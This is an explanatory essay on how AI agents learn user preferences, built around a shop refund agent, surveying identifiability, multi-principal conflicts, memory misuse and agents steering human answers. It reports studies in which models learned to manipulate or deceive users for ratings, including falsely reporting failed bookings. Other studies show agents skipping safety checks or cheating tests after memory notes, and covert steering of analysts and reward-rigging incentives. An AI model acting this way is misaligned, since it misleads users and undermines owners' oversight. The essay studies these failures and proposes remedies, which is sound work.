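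Suppose the shop has had a dozen late refund requests and the owner granted them all. Every one came from a long-standing customer who wrote politely and wanted a small sum. She might require all three features, some of them, or none. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules, the loosest being "always refund", and each fits all twelve decisions. Granting another hundred requests with the same three features wouldn't rule out any of them.

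Three questions would show which features the owner requires, each about a customer who lacks only one of them. The agent first asks about a rude, long-standing customer who wants a small sum. If the owner would refuse to pay, she requires politeness; otherwise she doesn't. The agent then asks about a polite new customer who wants a small sum, and a polite, long-standing customer who wants a large one. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 possible rules, but 20 such questions are enough.

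The agent has to know which features matter, though. Suppose the owner relented because all twelve customers were returning unwanted gifts. If the agent doesn't record which purchases were gifts, it will attribute her decisions to something else.

The agent also has to assume that each feature counts separately. The owner might overlook any one shortcoming but not two. She would then say yes to all three questions, and the agent would conclude that she always gives refunds and would refund $400 to a rude stranger. Three features make eight kinds of customer, and if any combination can matter, she could decide each kind either way. Of the 256 possible rules, 128 fit her past refunds, and the agent needs seven questions to find the right one. With 20 features, it would need over a million questions. A few answers are enough only if the agent already has a good idea of what kind of rule to expect.

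*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes a way for robots to ask about what earlier teaching left unclear. The robot keeps what it learned about features that people demonstrated clearly, discards its beliefs about the others, and learns about those only from the answers to its questions. It also explains each question to draw the person's attention to the neglected features. A refund agent could likewise tell the owner that it has never seen her deal with a rude customer, then ask about one.

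### Telling wants from mistakes

Suppose the owner refuses nearly every late request she gets on Friday afternoons. She may want a stricter policy on Fridays, or she may be tired and refusing people she would rather have paid. Either explanation predicts the same refusals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make.

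They describe a person as a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*. The reward function gives a number for how much she wants each action in each situation. The planner turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and lapses. Her behaviour is π = *p*(*R*). The proof assumes the agent knows π perfectly, so it could predict her every decision and would learn nothing more by watching her. Even so, for any *R*, some *p* produces exactly that behaviour. For instance, a planner could ignore its reward function and always output π.

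Preferring the simplest explanation of the owner's behaviour may not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. For example, the owner might want nothing and act from fixed habit, want exactly what she does and never make a mistake, or want the opposite of everything she does and get it wrong every time. Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour and a line or two of code. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is probably longer because it needs extra detail, such as how much tiredness affects her on Fridays.

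Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which both the wants and the planner are reversed. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand, which is consistent with two opposite aims. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers.

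Most people could tell which it was by watching Alice when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such observers already assume a great deal about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions, but people must share many of them, because people often agree about who is being irrational.

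For the refund agent, it might be enough to assume that the owner's decisions on a calm morning reflect her wishes better than those on a Friday afternoon. Asking her which decisions she stands by is also sensible, but her reply is behaviour too, and the agent has to assume that she knows what she wants. An agent that only had to copy her would not need these assumptions and could refuse people on Fridays as she does. The difference between copying her decisions and learning her wishes matters when the agent meets cases unlike hers, or when she hopes it will avoid her mistakes.

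### Prior knowledge and stated reasons

Language models learn many of these assumptions from human writing. *From Weights to Words* (2026) contrasts language models with the standard statistical model of preferences, which treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for choosing one. Language models that were asked to explain people's choices reliably gave reasonable explanations. Putting the learned preferences into words also improved preference learning in two experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, each with about 450 people. A refund agent built on such a model would treat the size of a refund as a more likely reason for a decision than the customer's initials. These assumptions would help least with an owner whose reasons were unusual.

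People can also give reasons. "I don't care if they're rude" eliminates four of the eight rules, and "I only care whether they're regulars" leaves one. *QuickLAP* (2025), a method for machines that share control with a person, uses one language model to identify which features a remark refers to and another to work out how to update the estimate of the person's preferences about them.

Even a vague remark can help. *Masked IRL* (2025) paired demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay close", which omits what to stay close to. On the preferences used in training, methods that used the instruction to exclude irrelevant features did significantly better than a method that only fed the instruction to the model.

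These replies answer the claim that learning preferences is impossible, since nobody proposes an agent that starts with no assumptions. But they don't guarantee that the agent's assumptions fit this owner. A model that can always give a plausible reason for her answers may give one that isn't hers, and the mistake is harder to notice because the reason is plausible.

### The Electric Elves

One research group tried to transfer decisions gradually to agents long before language models. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system the group used at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

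In the first version, Friday asked the user what to do at each decision and recorded the answer with about a dozen facts about the situation. A standard program turned these records into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. Friday also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and learned a second tree from those replies. It used the second tree to decide whether to ask, and the first to choose an action when it didn't ask.

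Early tests went well. But once Friday had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely when the user didn't reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers told it to act alone after five minutes without a reply, and then ran it around the clock.

Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. It also over-generalised from a few examples and, when it reached the time limit, volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was following its learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't include the nuisance to everyone else, and a user's approval of one short delay doesn't show whether they would accept fifty.

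Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might eventually have learned to handle all this, but only from a great deal of data. They replaced the trees with a Markov decision process, a planning method in which the designers specify how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. Friday could now compare whole sequences of actions, such as asking, delaying the meeting to gain time, asking again and then deciding alone. A wrong cancellation carried a heavy penalty, so Friday asked first. The program also ruled out delaying the same meeting four times.

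The designers' model shows why neither of Friday's simplest options worked. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone was worth 14.8 and waiting indefinitely for an answer was worth −277. Asking, then acting alone if no answer came in time, was worth 41.9. The best choice varied with the user's location and the kind of meeting, but the old Friday always followed the same plan once it decided to ask.

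Users could also set limits that Friday had to obey regardless of its calculations. Some users forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime, and some required it to ask them in particular situations.

Over seven months in 2000, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users they made at least half of the delays by themselves. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the serious mistakes, and that most of its remaining errors were like asking a few minutes too early. They were judging a system they had designed, although they also used it every day. A retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), lists the agents' changing autonomy among the project's unexpected problems.

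The users' answers had never shown how serious each mistake would be, so the designers fixed Friday by deciding this themselves rather than by collecting more answers.

### When several people answer

In a shop with four staff, the agent's questions may reach different people. Suppose the agent asks Maya about the rude customer, and she refuses the refund, though she doesn't mind large ones. It asks Tom about the large sum, and he also refuses, though he would have refunded the rude customer. If the agent treats both replies as the shop's, it will conclude that the shop only gives small refunds to polite customers. That rule is stricter than Maya's or Tom's, and nobody in the shop wants it.

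Training one model on everyone's answers can also hide a disagreement by averaging people's preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a standard method of learning from comparisons ranks options by their Borda count when the model doesn't know who made each comparison. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives.

Suppose the owner gives 55% of the answers and ranks cash first, store credit second, and refusal last. Her business partner gives the other 45% and ranks store credit first, refusal second, and cash last.

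| Option | Preferred to the first alternative | Preferred to the second alternative | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 55% (over credit) | 55% (over refusal) | 55% |
| Store credit | 45% (over cash) | 100% (over refusal) | 72.5% |
| Refusal | 45% (over cash) | 0% (over credit) | 22.5% |

The model would rank store credit highest, although most answers put cash first. If the agent had compared only cash and credit, cash would have won by 55 to 45. The result depends on which options the agent asked about and how many questions each partner answered. Store credit may be a fair compromise, but neither partner agreed to it, and the owner may have the right to decide alone.

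Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, argue that an agent with several principals needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts. They write its task as choosing the action *a* that maximises

Σ *w<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*),

where *U<sub>i</sub>* is the value of the action to person *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that person's weight. The agent must also respect rules about who can overrule whom and who may see what. Someone other than the agent has to set the weights. Ordinary training offers no such rule, because most of its examples contain a single user, so a model may side with whoever writes most assertively.

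Yang and colleagues tested 26 models and found that leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted. In one scenario, a chief executive tells the agent to halt work on a new model while an engineer asks it to continue. The tests fixed the right priorities in advance, so they measured whether models could follow a rule for settling conflicts, which is easier than finding a fair rule.

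Pooling can still be useful for some kinds of knowledge. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) gave each simulated user preferences about documents, such as section order and date format, and stated them only in the first round. It found that a memory shared between users can make agents better at their tasks but fail to preserve how each person wants the work done. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) therefore shares experience between users but stores each person's preferences separately. In the shop, everyone's agent could share the steps for filing a return, while Maya's and Tom's views on rudeness were stored separately under their names. The owner would still have to decide whose view applied to a refund.

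### Preferences applied where they don't belong

An agent can also be right about a preference and wrong about where it applies. For example, the agents that Li and colleagues tested carried work settings into users' personal lives. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this error can become.

The new experiments began with 20 minor programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent first asked for confirmation, the user told it something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote itself a note. In a fresh session, the same model received the note and a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as making a large payment. If the agent had looked around, it would have found a reason to check with the user first.

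Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. The notes came only from programming, but they affected everyday tasks about as much.

The user's remark could mean that the agent shouldn't ask again about this chore, about trivial chores, or about anything. The agents tended to write down something close to the broadest reading. A model rated 599 of the notes and classified 93% of them as broader than what the user had said.

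Better notes would solve only part of the problem. When agents received the original conversation instead of a note, they still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs. Notes that looked broader also didn't consistently lead to more unsafe actions, so an owner who reads the notes could miss the danger. The rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every task so that going ahead was wrong and loaded the note every time.

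*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on less dangerous cases. Each of its 1,227 pairs has the same preference and request but different circumstances, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market stall. In one version they can afford a hand-poured cup, and in the other they have only enough credit for the self-service urn.

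When models chose from four prepared replies, they got both versions right in 24% to 66% of pairs. When they wrote their own replies, they got both right in 4% to 18% of pairs and applied the preference both times in 71% to 92%. Opus 5 chose the cheaper coffee from the list, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. Another model judged the written answers, and Lu and colleagues excluded those that covered both possibilities without committing to one.

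Models also misapply preferences in formal letters. In *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), one model began a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" because the user liked humour. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the preferences that suited a letter and 86% of those that didn't, so it barely distinguished between them. GPT-5.2 applied 87% of the suitable preferences and 41% of the unsuitable ones. All the models could recall the preferences perfectly, so memory was not the problem.

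Telling models to use only suitable preferences cut Gemini's use of unsuitable ones to 13% and GPT-5.2's to 22%, and only slightly reduced their use of suitable ones. That is a large gain for one instruction, but in PairPref a stricter instruction helped models more when they chose replies than when they wrote them.

More elaborate memory can make an agent's personalization worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement and repetition. Adding memory lowered their scores by 26% to 61%, and systems that built summaries or profiles of the user tended to do worse than simple retrieval. Some of the drop was inevitable, because an agent with no memory has few personal details to misuse.

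A more capable model might not solve this. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that misuse of preferences became more pronounced as models became more capable. Liang and colleagues got more mixed results. They had agents repair outdated software tests, where changing the test was correct, and then gave them tasks whose tests could be passed only by cheating. Notes from the repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29% to 74%, but raised the rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model they tested, only from 18% to 19%.

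An agent can infer a preference the user never expressed. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), simulated users mentioned during unrelated chats that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers. Most models recorded this nearly every time. With such a description stored, three models left a critical item out of later answers more often, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Someone who finds numbers hard may want a cost explained more clearly, but is unlikely to want it left out.

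A partial remedy is to store each lesson with the conditions under which it applies. *TellOnce* (2026) turns a user's corrections into rules with a stated scope and explicit checks, which it runs while the agent works. Agents complied with 70.1% of the applicable preferences this way, compared with 55.0% when they had the rules only as ordinary text. For the hospital refund, the shop's agent could record that the customer was ill, polite and long-standing, and that the sum was small. The program would then compare those details with the next request before paying. If any differed, the agent would have a reason to ask.

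## How an agent's questions shape the answers it learns from

Even a careful record of the shop owner's decisions may not show what she wanted. The agent chose the question, described the customer and often suggested an answer. If any of this affected her reply, some of what the agent stores as her preference came from the agent.

### Letting a coin decide what the agent favours

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this kind of influence. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour using Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The board would keep the service only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the board had not said how to measure productivity.

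*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices about method that the analysts had to make, each between two defensible options. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could adjust for differences between farms, or compare how much enrolled farms and other farms had changed. They could cover all members or only those enrolled, and they could count every farm equally or give bigger producers more weight. Each choice could move the result by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. The analysts then recommended whether to expand or end the service.

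For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip selected one option, and hidden instructions told the agent to argue for it. The agent also had to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

In the trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four choices about method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Reversing the coin changed the share of analysts who chose a given option by 72 percentage points, from roughly 14% to 86%.

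The coin had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, at 17 points, which could be chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier leanings alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that an owner who makes the final decision on every refund could still be following the agent, if the agent has already decided which facts about the customer to show her.

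In 77% of the decisions, the agent argued for its position before the analyst had taken one. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

More than half the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views. People made a similar mistake long before AI agents. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which estate agents received listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed them as much as they swayed students, but the estate agents mostly denied it, while the students admitted it. So the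 shop owner can't tell how much the agent influenced her from whether a decision felt like her own.

The analysts had less reason to resist the agent's view than she would. They knew the statistical methods but not the farming, and both options were reasonable, so an analyst with no view lost little by accepting the agent's. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they accepted its view without being convinced. The trial also used a single task with invented data, and nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience.

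It isn't clear how much expertise protects people. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss a modest difference. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) watched 20 professionals do a data science task with an agent. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but they finished less of the task.

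The agent was also useful. Serious flaws appeared in 6% of the analyses done with it and 55% of those done without AI, and the median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without AI. The comparison is weak because the group without AI had only 11 people, all of whom had chosen to work that way. Still, a remedy that stopped the agent from giving advice could do more harm than good.

### How the agent's preference becomes hers

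An agent can influence someone without hidden instructions. When Anthropic's researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. A refund agent will also have leanings, and they can show in its wording ("the customer claims the pan arrived scratched"), in the order of the options, or in a label that marks one as recommended.

Suppose the owner has never decided whether to give cash or store credit for a scratched pan, and without a recommendation would choose each half the time. The agent asks about these cases as they come up and recommends credit. If she follows the recommendation as often as the analysts did, she chooses credit 86% of the time. The agent assumes that each answer is 90% reliable and, as before, stops asking when one option is two answers ahead. It will record a preference for credit 97% of the time, after 2.6 questions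 on average, and will estimate its chance of being wrong at 1.2%.

With neutral questions, the agent would record credit only half the time and would need four questions on average. Leading questions would therefore make it seem to learn faster.

A firm preference would protect the owner only partly. If she always chose cash on her own, but gave way 60% of the time, as the analysts who had already taken a side did, the agent would record credit as her choice 69% of the time. These figures assume that each answer is independent and use rates from people who knew little about the subject, so the agent would probably record her preference more accurately than this.

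In the next work loop, the agent finds the note and gives credit without asking. The owner sees a few of these refunds in her evening review, remembers choosing credit herself, and corrects nothing. The agent now asks less often and she rarely corrects it, which is what she would see if it had really learned what she wanted. If the agent later checks the rule with her, it may describe credit as her usual policy, which makes it harder for her to reconsider. The agent may also merge the note into a wider rule that covers chipped enamel.

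The note could also affect how the agent presents new cases. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that giving a programming agent a belief tilted its data analysis towards that belief, even though nobody asked for a particular result. The researchers assigned those beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that notes learned from a user have the same effect. But an agent that expects the owner to choose credit might well describe the scratch as minor.

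If a hundred shops use the same model, they may all end up with the same recorded preference. An outsider could mistake this for a hundred owners agreeing. Anthropic's researchers warn of this kind of false consensus among teams that share a model.

An agent could correct for its influence by giving less weight to answers that match its recommendation. Suppose the owner always accepts a recommendation of credit when she wants credit, and accepts it 60% of the time when she wants cash. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that she wants credit by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, whereas the agent had been multiplying them by nine. Starting from even odds, it would need five acceptances in a row instead of two to bring its chance of error below the 7.5% limit. To make this correction, the agent has to store each recommendation with her answer.

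### When training rewards influence

The agent in the trial had nothing to gain by winning the analysts over, but training can create that incentive. A model trained on users' ratings, for example, is rewarded for pleasing users even when it hasn't helped them. An agent trained on the owner's approvals might learn to ask "Shall I follow your usual policy?" because she can say yes at once, even though her answer would teach it almost nothing.

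In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. For example, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed.

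In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the users were open to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everybody else properly, so a check of ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem. Adding safety training or filtering out bad responses with another model helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. The users were language models with weaknesses the researchers had written, so the experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people.

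A milder version happened with real users the next year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the changes together had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

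Ratings are a poor safeguard because people can be satisfied with advice that works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it by a factor of about five to eight. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5% of people called one of these advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral adviser. A company that trained on those ratings would have had almost no signal against the adviser that promoted the worse option.

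### Memory and agreement

Stored memory could add to the problem, because an agent that knows someone's opinions has more to agree with. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found larger effects in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without those conversations as context. A stored profile of the user generally increased undue agreement the most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added text was synthetic and unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from the length of the input. Models echoed a user's views more only when they could infer those views from the conversations.

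*PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models on cases in which a stored memory could reinforce a user's bias, and the median failure rate was 97%. The researchers designed these cases to provoke the fault, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday use. The agents in OP-Bench also agreed too readily when they had memory. The evidence supports the claim that memory can make models more agreeable, though the size of the effect varies widely between models and kinds of memory.

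Suppose the shop's agent has a note that the owner dislikes being generous to customers who repeatedly return things. When the loyal customer sends back a fourth pan, an agreeable agent may recommend refusing the return and leave out that the customer spends $2,000 a year. The owner would refuse, and the agent would count that as further support for the note.

### Choosing whom to ask, and when

An agent can also influence what it learns by choosing whom to ask and when, even if it changes nobody's opinion and every answer is sincere. Suppose the owner wants staff to call customers about damaged pans before paying, while Tom, who works for her, pays at once. An agent scored on how quickly it closes cases would do better by asking Tom. If it were scored on money saved, it could ask the owner on Friday afternoons, when she refuses nearly everything.

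*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes when an agent benefits from influencing the answers it learns from. The agent learns its goal while acting on what it has learned so far. It tries to score as highly as possible on whatever goal it ends up with, so it has a reason to end up with an easy one.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. The child can get a high score more easily as a banker. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. The researchers call this kind of learning process *riggable*.

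A process is *unriggable* if no plan the agent could follow changes what it expects to learn on average. In symbols, the sum

Σ *P*(*h* | π) *E*[*R* | *h*]

must be the same for every plan π. Here *h* is a complete history of what the agent did and saw, and *E*[*R* | *h*] is the average of the goals it might hold after that history, weighted by their probabilities. The condition must also hold from any point partway through. With the parents who disagree, the sum is "banker" for one plan and "doctor" for the other, so the process fails the test.

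An unriggable process can still let the agent's choices influence what it learns. Suppose each parent's answer depends on a separate coin flip. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so it can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask, but when the parents disagree, its choice still determines what it learns. Preventing this requires the stronger condition that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control. For example, if the parents always agree but the child doesn't know on what, asking either one reveals the answer.

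Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a simulated agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner with one whose goal was fixed by what the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner did | Score by its own goal | Score by the correct goal | Other learner's score |
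|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin flips | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unknown | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner wasted steps asking a question whose answer it already knew, because only hearing the answer would settle its goal. In the second, it knew that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoided asking. Until it asked, its goal stayed half "banker", and the money still had some value. A refund agent with the same incentive would avoid questions that it expected to lead to extra work.

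The other learner has what Armstrong and colleagues call a counterfactual goal, which they illustrate with instructions about an envelope. An agent told to pursue whatever goal somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change that goal. If the envelope will be filled an hour from now, the agent can write the goal itself. If the goal is whatever somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent again can't change it, even by writing its own message.

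The owner's refund decisions from before she had an agent are something like the first envelope. They show what she did without the agent's influence, which is a further reason to have the agent read them. But they don't cover new products, and they go out of date as her views change. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process that people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An ask-a-human tool lets people modify the process in this way, so the shop can't fully meet the condition without giving up the corrections that protect it from stale preferences.

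The agent learned by trial and error to maximise a score on a grid of 12 squares. An ordinary language model that keeps notes doesn't calculate which future preference would be easiest to satisfy, so the result doesn't show that current agents choose whom to ask in this way. The risk would grow if a developer trained an agent over many work loops and scored it on how well it satisfied its own preference record. Training could then reward questions whose answers are easy to satisfy, even if the model never planned to ask them.

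### Getting an answer the agent did not supply

The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask neutral questions. Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents vary the order of the options, drop the recommendation, and give the best case for each side. They also suggest asking for the person's view first. Every agent in their trial favoured an option, so the trial can't show how well neutral questions or asking first would work.

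Neutral options take longer to read, and the agent still decides which ones to list. If it offers cash or credit, the owner may not think of sending a new pan. Neutral wording also leaves out a recommendation that could have saved her from a mistake. It would make sense for the agent to stay neutral about what she wants but tell her relevant facts, such as a legal duty to refund the customer.

Even when an agent asks for a person's view before making a recommendation, the person can still change their answer afterwards, as 60% of the analysts did when the agent disagreed. The agent should therefore save both the first and final answers. The change may be an improvement, since the agent may have told the person something they didn't know, but the record should show that it happened. If the person has no view yet, though, their first answer may be little more than a guess.

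If she says what she wants first, the agent's expectations may also affect its work less. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), GLM-5.2 was given an analysis task under two descriptions, one that fitted its existing beliefs and one that contradicted them. Its rate of reaching a particular conclusion differed by 88 percentage points between the two. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and to 54, still more than half the original gap, when the prompt also identified measurements taken after the exposure under study.

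An agent can also wait to ask for feedback until the person has seen the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, which the AI can influence by sounding confident. They trained models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses, and showed evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The resulting models served users' goals better than models trained on immediate ratings, including in tests with people.

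In the shop, the owner could judge a sample of refunds a month later, when she knows whether each customer came back or complained again. This would expose advice that sounded good but worked badly. It would help less in deciding how generous she wants to be, because no outcome settles that. The agent could also affect the outcomes she sees, for instance by making it harder to complain. She would also be judging too late to change the refunds already paid.

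The owner can use the trial's method to measure the agent's influence. Over the next 40 scratched pans, the agent could recommend cash for 20 and credit for the other 20, in random order. If she chose credit in 17 of the cases where the agent recommended it and in 3 of the others, her answers would mostly reflect the recommendation, and the agent shouldn't record a preference. If she chose credit in 15 of the first group and 14 of the second, the preference would be largely her own. She would have to agree to the test in advance, since the recommendations would be random. With only 40 cases, it could detect only a large effect. It would also miss any influence from how the agent described the customers, so she should sometimes read the customer's own email and decide before the agent has written anything.
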